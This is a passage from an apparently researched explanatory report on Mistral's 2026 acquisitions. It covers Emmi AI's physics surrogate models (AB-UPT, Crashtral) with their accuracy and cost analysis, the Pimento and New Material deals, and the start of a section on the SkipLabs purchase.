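Neither BMW account mentions Emmi, and BMW credits Mistral with "model training capabilities" rather than simulation expertise. But by September, Mistral was presenting the BMW work as part of its physics AI programme in Munich, so Emmi's former staff may have joined that work.

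ASML has two projects with Mistral, and the older one produced the best result. Vision models on ASML's chipmaking machines detect faults in the printed patterns and have cut diagnosis from hours to eight minutes, Mistral told Reuters. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told shareholders in April that this saved "10 hours of downtime on very expensive equipment". That work predates Mistral's purchase of Emmi and involves recognising images, not simulating physics. The newer project, which Mistral announced at the conference, covers the design of high-performance parts and surrogate models, which are fast AI substitutes for a simulation and Emmi's speciality. Mistral wrote that ASML had "started working" on it with the "intent to demonstrate" its value, so there were no results to report.

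EDF signed a five-year agreement with Mistral to develop agents that can search the technical records of France's nuclear fleet and building sites (EDF, 2026). The agents are meant to help with maintenance, engineering and the construction of EDF's planned EPR2 reactors, and will have no part in the plants' control systems. This is work for language models and has little to do with physics AI, so Mistral could have done it without Emmi.

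CMA CGM had been a Mistral customer for more than a year. The Next Web wrote that Mistral was "positioning" the company within the new offering but did not describe simulation work. On this evidence, only ASML's newer project clearly requires Emmi's technology. Airbus is a likely user and BMW a possible one.

### Results by December

At the launch, Mistral did not disclose contract values, revenue targets or how widely customers would use the product. ActuIA's *EDF, BMW, Airbus* called concrete contracts "sparse" in its headline. Six months later, in December, Mistral said that ten leading manufacturers, including five of Europe's ten largest industrial companies, had chosen it in 2026 as their partner for "Sovereign AI" in engineering, meaning AI whose data, models and computing stay under the customer's control. It did not name the manufacturers or say how many were paying for physics models.

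The main technical result was Mistral Crash Dynamics, or Crashtral, Mistral's first general-purpose physics model, which it introduced on 3 December. It predicts in seconds how a whole vehicle deforms in a frontal collision. A conventional simulation of the same crash takes hours on hundreds or thousands of processor cores.

Mistral offers customers an early preview of Crashtral and plans to release it as an open-weight model in January 2027. The model does not yet cover side or rear impacts. Faisal (2026) reports in *Mistral Unveils Crashtral, a Physics AI That Simulates Car Crashes in Seconds* that Stellantis is testing the model on its own crash data, Tata Consultancy Services is evaluating it and Tata Motors is exploring a collaboration. Faisal does not name BMW among the testers. Mistral trained the model on simulations of publicly available vehicle designs, not on BMW's archive.

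A carmaker will have to supply some simulations of its own. Crashtral's average error on a pickup truck that was not in its training data was 106 millimetres, and it fell to 17 after further training on 100 simulations of that truck, Razzaq reports. Open weights let carmakers do this extra training without showing anyone their unreleased designs.

The commercial benefit is still an estimate. In *Mistral introduces Crashtral to bring physics AI simulations to automotive engineering* (Dotson, 2026), Brandstetter said that carmakers spend roughly 30% of the time between first design and production on crash simulation, and that car development could shrink from three years to two. Thirty percent of three years is about eleven months, so eliminating crash simulation would save slightly less than a year. Mistral also expects carmakers to keep simulating and physically crashing their best designs.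 Avoiding late redesigns might save more time, but Mistral has published no measurement from a customer.

Brandstetter also warned that one model may not work across many fields of engineering. In May, Mistral had said that the same class of model, with retraining, would transfer from cars to chips to turbines. The two statements are compatible, but together they imply that the business will be costly, because Mistral can reuse its methods but may need new data and a new model for each field. Half a year after the purchase, it had released one model, which covered a single type of crash.

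### Competitors

Nvidia, which supplies Mistral's chips, is also its largest competitor in physics AI. In November 2025 it unveiled Apollo, a family of open models for fields including structural mechanics, fluid flow, semiconductors and weather. Nvidia provides trained models and example workflows, which other companies adapt and build into their own products. Nvidia's *One Giant Leap for AI Physics* lists many of these companies, including several that already sell to engineers.

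Siemens is adding Nvidia's physics AI to its fluid-simulation program Simcenter STAR-CCM+. Synopsys uses the AI to make a first guess at the answer, and a conventional solver such as Ansys Fluent starts from that guess. The calculation finishes sooner, but the solver still produces the result, which may appeal to engineers who would not trust an AI prediction alone. Cadence used its own solver to generate thousands of simulations of a full aircraft and trained a model on them.

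PhysicsX is closer to what Emmi was. It sells carmakers, aerospace companies and energy companies a platform for managing simulation data and for training and running physics models. Luminary Cloud offers a similar service and worked with the defence company Northrop Grumman on nozzles for spacecraft thrusters. Rescale's platform combines conventional and AI simulations.

Manufacturers can also do some of this themselves. *Crash Assessment via Mesh-Based Graph Neural Networks and Physics-Aware Attention* (2026) describes crash-prediction work that used a vehicle model and computers from the Spanish carmaker SEAT. Part of the work was developed with PhysicsNeMo, Nvidia's free software for physics AI.

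Mistral differs from its competitors in offering the full stack that Mensch described at the May conference, to which Emmi has added physics models. A manufacturer could have one supplier for the agent that reads its test reports and the model that predicts how its designs behave in a crash. Open models do not set Mistral apart, since Apollo is open too, and being European does not distinguish it from Siemens. Mistral also lacks the solvers that engineers already use and trust, which Siemens, Synopsys and Cadence have. It generated Crashtral's training data with an open-source solver, and it wants its agents to operate customers' existing engineering tools, so it will depend partly on its competitors' software.

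Mistral also announced that it had agreed with Nvidia in October to develop public benchmarks and open datasets for physics models. The benchmarks are meant to let manufacturers compare the accuracy of different suppliers' models, which could include Mistral's and Nvidia's own.

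## How Emmi AI's simulation models work

Emmi's models learn from conventional simulations, so their accuracy means how closely they match the results of those simulations. To simulate airflow conventionally, an engineer takes the shape of a car or wing from a design program and divides the space around it into a mesh of millions of small cells. The engineer sets the conditions at the edges, such as the speed of the oncoming air, and a program called a solver calculates the pressure and velocity in every cell. Simulations of heat or stress follow the same steps with different equations. To simulate how a bracket bends under a load, the engineer divides the bracket itself into cells.

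### Why one design takes so long

For airflow, the solver uses the Navier–Stokes equations. They require that no air appears or vanishes inside a cell, and that the air changes speed or direction according to the forces on it. Each cell depends on its neighbours, so the solver cannot calculate them one at a time. Instead, it repeatedly corrects the values across the whole mesh until they almost stop changing. Large aircraft simulations may need thousands of these passes, according to *Learned Warm Starts for Steady Transonic RANS Simulations of Wing and Aircraft* (2026).

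Turbulence adds to the computation because the air behind a car breaks up into eddies of many sizes, some smaller than a millimetre. A mesh fine enough to capture them all would need far more computing power than any carmaker has, so engineers approximate. One common method, Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes (RANS), needs relatively little computing power because it calculates only the average flow and estimates the effect of the eddies. Large-eddy simulation calculates the larger eddies directly and estimates only the small ones, which is more accurate but much slower. Carmakers often combine the two, with RANS close to the car's surface and large-eddy simulation further out.

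Extra detail takes much more computation with any of these methods. Halving the width of every cell produces eight times as many cells. A simulation that follows the flow through time usually needs twice as many time steps as well, so the total computation grows about sixteenfold.

DrivAerML, a public collection of simulations of 500 variants of one car, uses the combined method with about 140 million cells per car. *AB-UPT*, a paper by Emmi's researchers (Alkin, Bleeker and colleagues, 2025), puts the cost at roughly $2,000 per simulation, assuming each machine rents for $3 an hour. That is nearly 670 machine-hours, or almost two days on a cluster of 16 machines. The simulations also require solver licences and specialists to prepare the mesh. Mistral argues that, as a result, engineers test a handful of designs when they should be exploring thousands.

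### Learning from finished simulations

A surrogate model is a fast substitute for the solver. Given a shape and a set of conditions, it uses a single pass through a neural network to predict the pressure, velocity or stress at every point, without the solver's repeated corrections.

To train it, engineers run the solver on several hundred designs and keep the results. The training program then adjusts the network until its predictions come close to them. The quantity that it tries to make small is called the loss, which in simple form is:

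L(θ) = (1 / MN) × Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖ f_θ(xᵢⱼ, Gᵢ, cᵢ) − yᵢⱼ ‖²

M is the number of finished simulations, numbered by i, and N is the number of points used from each one, numbered by j. Gᵢ is the shape in simulation i, cᵢ is the set of conditions (such as air speed), and xᵢⱼ is the position of point j. The solver's result at that point is yᵢⱼ, and f_θ is the network, with parameters θ. The double bars with the small 2 give the sum of the squared differences between the predicted values and the solver's. The two Σ signs add these sums over all points and simulations, and dividing by MN gives the average.

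If the solver gives a pressure of 100 at some point and the network predicts 97, that point contributes 9 to the sum. A prediction of 90 would contribute 100, so squaring penalises large errors heavily. The program works out which small change to θ would reduce the loss, makes the change and repeats. Training Emmi's main car model took 500 passes through 400 simulations, or 200,000 such changes.

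This loss does not include the Navier–Stokes equations. The network learns patterns from the examples, such as high pressure where air hits the front of a car, but its predictions for a new shape are not guaranteed to satisfy the equations.

### Geometry, surface and volume in AB-UPT

Emmi's best-known model is AB-UPT (Anchored-Branched Universal Physics Transformer). It is a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies language models, but it is much smaller than they are. The version for DrivAerML has 8.8 million parameters, while Mistral's first language model had about 800 times as many.

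AB-UPT represents a car and the air around it as points in three-dimensional space. One of its three branches, the geometry branch, describes the car's shape. It selects 16,384 points on the car's surface and combines each with information about its neighbours within a fixed radius, which captures local features such as the edge of a mirror. It then combines information from across the whole car.

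The surface branch predicts the pressure and friction on the bodywork. The volume branch predicts the pressure and velocity of the surrounding air, and its vorticity, a measure of how fast the air is spinning at each point. Both branches first take in the description from the geometry branch. In the DrivAerML version, four blocks follow. Some pass information between points in the same branch, and others pass it between the two branches. Seven more blocks then refine the surface and volume predictions separately.

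The exchange between branches matters because the air and the bodywork affect each other. The wake behind a car, for instance, lowers the pressure on its rear. When Alkin, Bleeker and colleagues split an earlier version into branches without exchange, the model ran faster but predicted surface pressure less accurately. They recovered the accuracy by adding the exchange and the separate final blocks.

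### Comparing each point with a limited set of anchors

Transformers use attention. For each point, the network calculates how relevant every other point is and averages their information, weighted by relevance. This suits airflow, since a change to a car's nose can alter the pressure at its tail. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of points.

Mistral says AB-UPT handles 9 million surface cells and 140 million volume cells on a single GPU. With full attention, each block would have to compare all 149 million points with one another, or about 22 quadrillion pairs (149 million squared).

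AB-UPT avoids this by choosing 16,384 surface points and 16,384 volume points at random as anchors. The anchors exchange information with one another, while every other point only receives information from them. In each block, the network compares a point with the anchors of only one branch, so predicting the full field takes 149 million × 16,384 comparisons, or about 2.4 trillion, roughly 9,100 times fewer than with full attention. Training takes even less computation because the program can leave out all the other points. With only the anchors, the network compares 16,384 × 16,384 pairs in each of the two branches, or about 537 million in total.

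The other points do not influence one another, so the GPU can process any number of them in batches. This is why a mesh of 149 million cells fits on one GPU.

The solver needs 140 million cells partly because small cells keep its calculation stable. A trained network doesn't have this constraint, so it can use far fewer points. In the paper's tests, doubling the anchors from about 4,000 to 8,000 reduced the loss on unseen cars by 8%, but doubling them from 32,000 to 64,000 reduced it by only 2%. With 131,000 anchors the model did worse on unseen cars, a sign that it had begun to memorise its training examples.

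In a separate test on AhmedML, a collection of 500 variants of a simplified car body, a plain transformer took 163 seconds to predict a full mesh. Adding anchors cut this to 2.6 seconds, with the same errors. The finished AB-UPT took 1.5 seconds.

The design also lets researchers build in the physical rule that the lines around which air spins never start or stop in mid-air. AB-UPT broke this rule when it predicted vorticity, a measure of the air's spin, directly. The researchers then had it calculate vorticity by comparing its predicted velocities at neighbouring positions, which satisfies the rule automatically. Accuracy stayed about the same.

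### Results on cars

Alkin, Bleeker and colleagues compared AB-UPT with eight other models on three car datasets. ShapeNet-Car is the simplest, with about 32,000 points per car, followed by AhmedML and DrivAerML. AB-UPT had the lowest error on every quantity in the main comparison. The table shows some of the DrivAerML results, for which the researchers trained the models on 400 cars and tested them on 50 others.

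| Model | Surface pressure error | Air velocity error | Vorticity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB-UPT | 3.82% | 5.93% | 35.1% |
| Plain transformer | 4.35% | 6.21% | 47.9% |
| Transolver | 4.81% | 6.78% | 38.4% |
| UPT (Emmi's starting point) | 7.44% | 8.74% | 90.2% |
| PointNet | 23.26% | 28.12% | 880.0% |

These are relative errors over the whole field. A model that predicted zero everywhere would have an error of 100%, so the pressure and velocity predictions are good and the vorticity predictions are rough. AB-UPT is modestly more accurate than the plain transformer on pressure and velocity, but its larger advantage is speed.

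Engineers often want only the drag and lift, which they get by adding up pressure and friction over the bodywork. AB-UPT's drag and lift figures closely matched the solver's on the DrivAerML test cars. Training took about seven hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU.

AB-UPT can also work directly from a design file, without the solver's mesh, which saves engineers a laborious step. The researchers described the loss of accuracy as fairly small, which is true for surface pressure, where the error rose from 3.82% to 4.14%, but not for vorticity, where it more than doubled, to 76.5%.

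The figures come from the model's developers. *CarBench* (2025), an independent comparison of car models, offers a partial check. Emmi's researchers supplied details of their training run, and the CarBench team repeated the evaluation and confirmed the reported performance.

AB-UPT's lead may have narrowed since. *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics* (Nerrise, Busch and colleagues, 2026) compares several models on DrivAerML and reports a surface pressure error of 3.7% for GeoTransolver, which is available through Nvidia's PhysicsNeMo software. The test cars differed, so this does not establish which model is better, but Emmi's result no longer looks exceptional.

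### From cars to aircraft

In October 2025, Emmi tested AB-UPT on two datasets from the simulation company Luminary Cloud. The tests, reported in *AB-UPT for Automotive and Aerospace Applications* (Alkin, Kurle and colleagues, 2025), used about 2,000 simulations of full-size sport utility vehicles and 1,698 of an airliner's body and wings. For these models, the researchers changed the loss from squared to absolute error, which gives less weight to a few large mistakes.

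AB-UPT again outperformed a plain transformer and Transolver, by small margins on most measures, and far outperformed DoMINO, another model in PhysicsNeMo. For estate versions of the vehicle, its average error in surface pressure was 7.4 pascals, compared with 7.7 for the transformer, 8.0 for Transolver and 43 for DoMINO. A larger AB-UPT reduced the error to 6.5 pascals.

The researchers also expressed that last figure as a relative error of 0.0064%, which makes the model look better than it is. They divided by the total air pressure of about 101,000 pascals, nearly all of which is atmospheric pressure. Drag depends on the much smaller change in pressure that the moving car causes. At the simulated speed of 30 metres per second, the pressure of the oncoming air is about 540 pascals, so an error of 6.5 pascals is a little over 1% of it, which is still a good result. The errors in friction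 and air velocity, which are not understated in this way, were about 5% and 2%.

For the airliner, the predicted drag and lift were never more than 2% off. The predicted friction and air velocity fields were less accurate, with errors of about 13% and 10% respectively. Local errors partly cancel when the program adds up forces over the whole aircraft, so accurate drag and lift do not guarantee that the predicted flow is accurate.

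Run time depended on how much of the field the user wanted. Predicting all 3 million surface points and 45 million volume points for a vehicle took 33.6 seconds, while predicting the surface alone took 2.1 seconds. Predicting the airliner's drag and lift from a simplified version of its shape with 200,000 points took 0.6 seconds.

The simple version required special training. The solver had refined its mesh around shock waves, the abrupt jumps in pressure that form when air over a wing passes the speed of sound. A model trained on those meshes became much less accurate when given an evenly spaced mesh of the same wing. An engineer with a new design has only the even mesh, because nobody yet knows where the shocks will be. The researchers solved the problem by using evenly spaced anchors during training.

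Emmi then produced its own aircraft data, about 30,000 three-dimensional wing simulations, which Paischer, Cotteleer and colleagues (2025) describe in *Going with the Speed of Sound*. Cotteleer, Kurle and colleagues noted in a workshop version of the paper that existing aerospace datasets often covered only two-dimensional slices of a wing, which leave out effects such as wingtip vortices.

The wings vary in span, sweep, taper and width at the root. *FSAN* (2026), which uses the dataset to train a different model, gives speeds of 0.43 to 0.87 times the speed of sound and wing angles from −10° to 10° relative to the oncoming air. Each simulation uses RANS and about 3.3 million cells, far fewer than a DrivAerML car simulation. Emmi chose to run more simulations with less detail in each, so the two collections contain a similar number of cells in total.

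### Particles in a reactor

Many industrial processes involve powders or grains as well as air. In a fluidised bed reactor, gas blows upwards through a mass of particles until they move like a boiling liquid. A conventional simulation has to track every particle and collision. *NeuralDEM* (2024) uses the example of a reactor with 500,000 particles. Simulating three seconds of its operation conventionally takes 1.2 million time steps for the particles and six hours on 64 processor cores.

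NeuralDEM treats particles as a continuous substance instead of following each one, and predicts how quantities such as their density change over time. Its fastest version reproduced the three seconds in 11 seconds on one GPU, almost 2,000 times faster than the solver, though on different hardware. That is still nearly four times slower than the reactor itself, so it falls short of the "real-time simulation" in the paper's title. The researchers expected further speedups to close the gap.

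### When the training simulations pay for themselves

The main expense of a surrogate is running the simulations to train it, so the saving depends on how many designs the company then tests. The example below assumes that a conventional simulation costs $2,000, as estimated for DrivAerML, and that the company checks 10% of its designs by re-simulating them with the solver. It leaves out staff time, simulations set aside for testing the model, and GPU rental, which would probably cost less than $100.

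| Training simulations | Cost of training data | Designs needed to break even | Net result after 300 designs | Net result after 2,000 designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | $800,000 | 445 | −$260,000 | +$2,800,000 |
| 100 | $200,000 | 112 | +$340,000 | +$3,400,000 |
| 10 | $20,000 | 12 | +$520,000 | +$3,580,000 |

The number of designs needed to break even is the number of training simulations divided by 0.9, the share of designs that skip the solver. The price of a simulation affects only how much money is at stake. Motorsport teams work through hundreds of designs within months, according to *Ground-Wing* (2026). A team that tested 300 designs would lose money with a training set of 400 simulations and save money with one of 100.

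Models trained on fewer simulations are usually less accurate, and the bottom row may not be usable. The number of simulations needed depends on how varied the designs are. For the airliner at a single speed, Alkin, Kurle and colleagues still predicted lift accurately with 56 training simulations instead of 448.

The calculation is similar for time. Suppose the company's cluster completes ten simulations a day. Testing 2,000 designs with the solver would take 200 days. Using a surrogate would take about 61 days: 40 to generate 400 training simulations, about one to train the model and make the predictions, and 20 to re-simulate a tenth of the designs. For 300 designs, the solver alone would be faster, taking 30 days instead of about 43.

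A company can also generate the surrogate's training data before a project begins, when nobody is waiting for it. During the project, engineers often need the result for one shape before they can draw the next, so a surrogate that returns a result in half a minute lets them try many more shapes in a day. A manufacturer with a suitable archive of old simulations, as BMW has for crashes, has already paid for much of its training data.

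### Shapes unlike the training data

Mistral says physics AI aims for one model for "an entire design family", rather than one for each part. Emmi tested its models on designs from the same family as the training designs, so its results support this aim for variations on a single car or aircraft. The results also suggest how narrow a family may have to be. Training on estate and fastback vehicles together improved the predictions for both. But adding quarter-size versions made training unstable, and a single airliner model for two flight speeds was slightly less accurate than a separate model for each.

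The study by Nerrise and colleagues, from Siemens and Stanford, tested five models trained on DrivAerML on four other collections, two of road vehicles and two of simplified car bodies. The models' surface pressure errors rose from between 4% and 28% on DrivAerML to between 58% and 204% on the new collections, which makes the predictions there useless. Siemens is adding physics AI to its own simulation software, so it has no obvious interest in making surrogates look bad.

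The usual remedy is fine-tuning, or continuing the training with a few simulations of the new kind. With ten of them, the pressure errors fell to between 8% and 49%. But fine-tuning beat a new model trained from scratch on the same ten simulations in only 17 of 40 comparisons. It also made the models less accurate on their original data. Transolver's error on DrivAerML rose from 4% to 35% after fine-tuning on another collection of cars. Mixing selected old simulations into the new training largely prevented this.

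These counts exclude AB-UPT because it needed extra mesh data, so the percentages do not describe Emmi's model directly. However, Mistral's crash model shows a similar pattern. Its error on an unfamiliar pickup truck was large but fell sharply after further training.

Zhou, Barati Farimani and colleagues were more hopeful in *Cross-Domain Pretraining for Steady-State Neural CFD Surrogates* (2026). They trained one model on six collections of cars and wings, including Emmi's, and tested it on a simplified car, a submarine, a combat aircraft and a passenger plane. Without further training, its errors ranged from 31% to 90%. After training on eight simulations of each new type, its errors ranged from 9% to 33%, compared with 23% to 63% for a model trained from scratch. Pretraining also helped when they used AB-UPT's design instead of their own choice of network.

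The two studies seem to disagree about the value of earlier training. Zhou and colleagues used a broader mix of data, but that cannot fully explain the difference, because even their model trained earlier on DrivAerML alone did much better than one starting from scratch. Training time may explain more. In their main comparison, Zhou and colleagues adjusted the models only 400 times on the new simulations, which favours a model with earlier training, whereas Nerrise and colleagues continued until the results stopped improving. Earlier training may therefore save more computing than data, though Zhou and colleagues also report needing one-eighth as many simulations to reach the same error.

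Emmi's wing data was useful in the tests, but training on more varied data worked better. A model trained only on those wings reached an error of 19% on the simplified car after eight simulations, while the model trained on all six collections reached 9%.

Wings may be an easier case than vehicles. *SuperWing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) simulated 4,239 varied wing shapes under a range of conditions, rather than small variations on one standard wing. Models trained on the results also made good predictions for two well-known aircraft test shapes without fine-tuning. That suggests a varied training set can widen the family of shapes a model can handle, though it requires more simulations.

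It is hard to tell in advance whether a new design is too unusual. Nerrise and colleagues measured how closely the shapes in each collection resembled the DrivAerML cars and found that resemblance did not predict whether fine-tuning would help. The collections also differed in solver, scale and treatment of turbulence, which a comparison of shapes does not capture.

### Solver errors, rare conditions and certification

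Alkin, Bleeker and colleagues acknowledge that a surrogate can be only as accurate as the simulations it is trained on, and that RANS is often unreliable when the flow separates, or breaks away from a surface. This is a concern for Emmi's wing dataset, which relies on RANS and includes steep angles at high speed, where separation is likely. A model could reproduce those simulations perfectly and still give wrong results for a real wing, and only wind-tunnel or flight measurements would reveal the error.

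Rare conditions reduce accuracy even within a familiar family of vehicles. Most estate vehicles in the October tests had a downward force of more than 200 newtons. AB-UPT was less accurate for the few that had much less, or a slight upward force, because its training data contained few such examples. Engineers may care most about these cases, since a car that lifts at speed is dangerous.

Average error can hide these failures. *Learned Warm Starts* warns that, near the speed of sound, a model may be accurate over most of a wing but put a shock wave in the wrong place. This would barely change the average error, although the shock's position affects both the drag and the loads on the structure.

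To certify a product, a manufacturer has to show that the particular product is safe, including at the extremes of its use. A low average error over 50 test cars is weak evidence for that, and AB-UPT does not estimate the uncertainty of its predictions. Mistral itself keeps solvers for verification, so manufacturers would presumably continue to rely on solvers and physical tests for approval.

*Learned Warm Starts for Steady Transonic RANS Simulations of Wing and Aircraft* describes starting the solver from a surrogate model's prediction, as Synopsys does. This saves less time than skipping the solver, but a poor prediction mainly adds computation and is less likely to affect the design.

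## Pimento and New Material: turning models into finished products

Mistral's next two deals brought in people who design the software others use to work with AI models. Pimento, a small Paris company, sold a tool for making advertisements with AI. Mistral confirmed on 21 September 2026 that it was buying the company (Dina, *Mistral buys Paris adtech startup Pimento in its third acquisition of 2026*, 2026). In mid-October, New Material, a studio that designs AI tools for businesses, announced that Mistral had acquired it.

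### What a legal department needs besides a model

A company can try a language model in minutes, but getting staff to use it every day takes much more work. FrenchWeb's *Avec New Material, MISTRAL veut maîtriser le passage du modèle au produit* (2026) gives the example of a legal department. A model can summarise a contract that a lawyer pastes into a chat window. But the department keeps its contracts in its own systems, and some contracts are confidential even within the company. A lawyer who relies on a summary must also be able to find the clause it is based on. Other tasks involve comparing two versions of a contract or getting a change approved.

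An application around the model has to handle all this. Suppose a lawyer asks whether a supplier may raise its prices this year. The application checks which contracts that lawyer may open, searches only those, and gives the model the relevant passages and the question. The permission check has to come first, because a model given a confidential document may repeat parts of it in its answer. The application displays the answer next to the price clause so the lawyer can compare them. If the lawyer drafts an amendment, the application sends it to the person who must approve it.

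A sales team could use the same model, but its documents, permissions and checks would be different. FrenchWeb notes that a tool is less appealing if the lawyer has to switch between programs and copy everything across. A more capable model would not remove that inconvenience.

### Pimento's route from brief to advertisement

Florent Facq and Tomás Yany founded Pimento in October 2022. Facq had been a director at Pass Culture, the French state scheme that gives young people money to spend on culture, and Yany had been an engineer at Apple and the medical-AI company Nabla, according to Paquette and Rees (2026), in *Mistral AI boucle le rachat d’une start-up spécialisée dans la pub*. Their first product made moodboards, the collages of images and colours that designers use to agree on a look before production. Partech and Cygni Capital led a €3 million seed round in December 2023. By the time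 of the sale, Pimento had moved on to producing finished advertisements.

The process began with a brief, a short description of an advertisement's goal and audience. A marketer with only a vague idea could develop it by answering questions from Pimento's AI, Pix. For a new sun cream, useful questions might be who buys it, what sets it apart and where the advertisement will run.

The marketer also supplied the brand's identity (logo, colours, tone and style rules). Someone using a general chatbot might have to describe these again for each advertisement. Kitson lists past campaign results as a third source of information. If advertisements showing people on a beach had drawn more clicks than pictures of the bottle, the software could take that into account.

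Pimento generated slogans and images from this material. It could also place a product in an advertising format that had already worked for the same brand or another, according to G2's *Pimento Reviews*, a software-review entry that reads like Pimento's own marketing.

Marketers could then edit the design, because Pimento kept text, shapes and logos as separate layers. They could change "20% off" to "30% off", or translate the slogan, without altering anything else. Many image generators produce a single flat picture, so correcting a wrong price can mean regenerating the whole image and getting a different background. Once the design was edited, the software could turn it into a video banner or an Instagram story of up to eight seconds and post it directly to the customer's campaign.

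According to G2's entry, the main benefit is faster and cheaper production, which also lets marketing teams test more ideas. The entry also claims, without evidence, that short videos can raise the share of viewers who click by up to 20%. Even if the figure is right, a company needs a large audience to detect the effect. Suppose 1% of viewers click on the original advertisement and 1.2% click on the new one. By the usual statistical standards, the company would have to show each version to about 43,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing ten versions would take about 430,000 viewings. Cheaper production therefore helps large advertisers more than small ones, which have too few viewers to test many versions.

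### A small business with well-known customers

Pimento claimed on its website to have more than 180 brands as customers, including online retailers, cosmetics companies and food companies, Dina reported. Numeum's *Pimento*, an entry in a French directory of generative-AI companies, gives a figure of more than 1,000 teams and names Fever, Joko and the advertising agencies Havas and VML. The figures may count different things, since one agency can have many teams and some users may never have paid.

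The accounts suggest that most customers spent little. Pimento had operating income of €730,000 in 2025 and a net loss of almost €650,000, according to Paquette and Rees. If all the income came from the 180 brands, each paid about €4,000 a year on average. The true average may be lower, because operating income in French accounts can include subsidies as well as sales.

This income equalled less than 0.1% of Mistral's $1 billion target for annual recurring revenue. The reported prices for Pimento, from €3.8 million to €12.7 million, would be high for a loss-making business of that size unless the buyer wanted something besides this income.

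### Why Mistral wanted the developers

Mistral told AFP that Pimento's staff would join its engineering and product teams to work on Vibe, its AI agent. Facq wrote on LinkedIn that the team would focus on Vibe's user experience. In the statements Dina reports, neither Mistral nor Facq described the purchase as a move into advertising.

A source close to the deal also told Paquette and Rees that Mistral was less interested in Pimento's customers than in its staff's skills. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the source called Vibe "our" conversational agent. The remark therefore probably came from inside Mistral and repeats the company's position.

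Press accounts differed on the purpose of the deal. Kitson wrote that Mistral was moving into creating and optimising online marketing campaigns, but quoted nobody from either company in support. That reading seems to be based on what Pimento sold. In the headline *Mistral investit des millions pour racheter...une boite de pub*, Belfiore (2026) jokes about Mistral buying an advertising firm, but the summary gives the aim as strengthening Vibe with Pimento's developers. The companies' statements and Pimento's modest income favour Belfiore's version.

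The purchase therefore looks much like an acqui-hire. Paquette and Rees described the future of the advertising business as an open question. Pimento's engineers and product staff are moving to Vibe, which would leave few people to maintain the old software or support the brands that use it. Mistral could sell the software, shut it down or build parts of it into Vibe.

### What Pimento's team could add to Vibe

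Vibe grew out of two earlier products, the chatbot Le Chat and the programming assistant Mistral Code. While a chatbot answers one message at a time, an agent such as Vibe can carry out a task with many steps, use other software and return a finished result. At its May conference, Mistral presented Vibe as a tool for long tasks such as coding and research.

Misunderstandings do more harm in longer tasks. A chatbot user who gets an unhelpful answer can rephrase the question within seconds, but an agent that spends half an hour researching the wrong competitors wastes the user's time and Mistral's computing power. Pimento had worked on a similar problem with Pix, which asked marketers questions to help them decide what they wanted before the resource-intensive work began.

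Pimento's editing tools are also relevant to Vibe, because someone who asks for a presentation will usually want to correct one chart or sentence without having the agent redo the rest, just as a marketer wants to change a price without altering the picture. Pimento's method of storing a brand's identity could help Vibe produce documents in a company's own style.

These connections are inferences from what Pimento built. Mistral and Facq described the work only in general terms, and no feature of Vibe can yet be traced to the team, which had been at Mistral for at most about ten weeks by early December. A better user experience may also come from many small changes that nobody would credit to one group. Mistral bought SkipLabs in November to address a separate problem, checking the code that Vibe writes.

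### What kind of deal New Material was

The best evidence suggests that Mistral bought New Material. FrenchWeb reported on 16 October that New Material had announced its own acquisition, and counted the deal as Mistral's fourth known acquisition of 2026, after Koyeb, Emmi and Pimento. By that count, SkipLabs was the fifth.

The link to New Material's announcement describes the studio as joining Mistral. That wording alone would not show whether Mistral bought the studio, since companies use it both for purchases and for teams that change employer. Koyeb, for example, also said it was "joining" Mistral when it had signed a definitive agreement to be sold. The companies did not disclose New Material's price or how many people were involved, and it is unclear whether Mistral bought the company's shares or only some of its assets and contracts.

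In practice the difference may be small. A design studio owns little besides its client contracts and past work, and its value lies mostly in its staff. If the staff had all left, Mistral would have had almost nothing, whereas with Koyeb or Emmi it would at least have kept working software or trained models.

New Material claimed six years of experience in industries including cars, retail, law and health. FrenchWeb describes designing an AI product as working out what users have to accomplish, then building software that helps them do it. In the legal example, the designer would have to find out how lawyers approve an amendment before deciding where to put an approval button, and the developers would have to connect that button to the department's existing systems. New Material handled both the design and how the finished tool worked inside the company using it.

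### Solutions Design and its customers

New Material's team will form a new unit at Mistral called Solutions Design, which will design and develop tools with customers. Pimento's staff work on a single product that all Vibe users share.

Mistral already offered to help customers choose uses for AI, adapt models and put them into service. It says it builds tailored systems jointly with organisations in finance, manufacturing, defence, energy and the public sector. Such projects made up most of its business, according to Mensch in Davos, so New Material strengthens an established part of the company. New Material's value will depend on whether customers' employees use the resulting tools more than the ones Mistral built before.

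Such work can grow only as fast as the staff who do it, so Mistral has Solutions Design report customers' needs to the teams that develop its products. FrenchWeb explains that if several companies want to see the documents an answer is based on, Mistral can build that feature once and offer it to all of them.

Suppose ten customers want the function and each custom version takes 30 working days to build. Building all ten would take 300 days. If a shared version takes 60 days to build and another five to adapt for each customer, the total is 110 days. With only two customers, the shared version would take 70 days and the custom ones 60, so Mistral has to judge early which requests will recur.

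Some requests will not produce tools that Mistral can reuse for other customers. A bank and a hospital may both need to trace an answer to its source, but they store documents in different systems and follow different rules about who may read them. A carmaker that pays for a tool built around its own methods may also object if Mistral offers it to a competitor. Customer contracts will have to specify what Mistral may reuse.

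Mistral's larger rivals are investing in the same kind of work. FrenchWeb names OpenAI and Anthropic, and L'Informé, which published Paquette and Rees's report, has covered the opening of an OpenAI consulting company in France. Both have far more money to hire designers and engineers. Mistral can offer customers a tool that runs on their own servers with an open-weight model. This matters most in fields such as law and health, where New Material had experience and where people handle confidential documents daily.

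## SkipLabs: checking code written by AI agents

Three weeks after the reports about New Material, Mistral bought SkipLabs, a Paris-based company that develops tools for checking whether programs are correct. Its six engineers are joining Mistral to form a new team called Language, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral rachète SkipLabs et crée une équipe dédiée aux langages* (2026), published on 6 November. The team aims to build tools that validate and test AI-generated code before developers receive it, according to LeMagIT's *IA agentique et programmation réactive* (2026). Mistral's agent, Vibe, produces such code.

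### From Hack to Skipper

Julien Verlaguet founded SkipLabs in 2022, though Tech Lead Journal's *Creator of Meta's Hack*, an interview with him, also calls him a co-founder without naming another founder. He is best known for Hack, a programming language he created at Facebook. In 2011 he was working there on tools that searched the company's code for security flaws without running it. Most of the code was in PHP, which doesn't require programmers to state what kind of value a variable holds. If code called a function named "render" and many components had one, the tools could not determine which would run. Hack added optional types, labels that specify the kind of value each part of a program accepts and returns. Facebook now uses more than 100 million lines of Hack.

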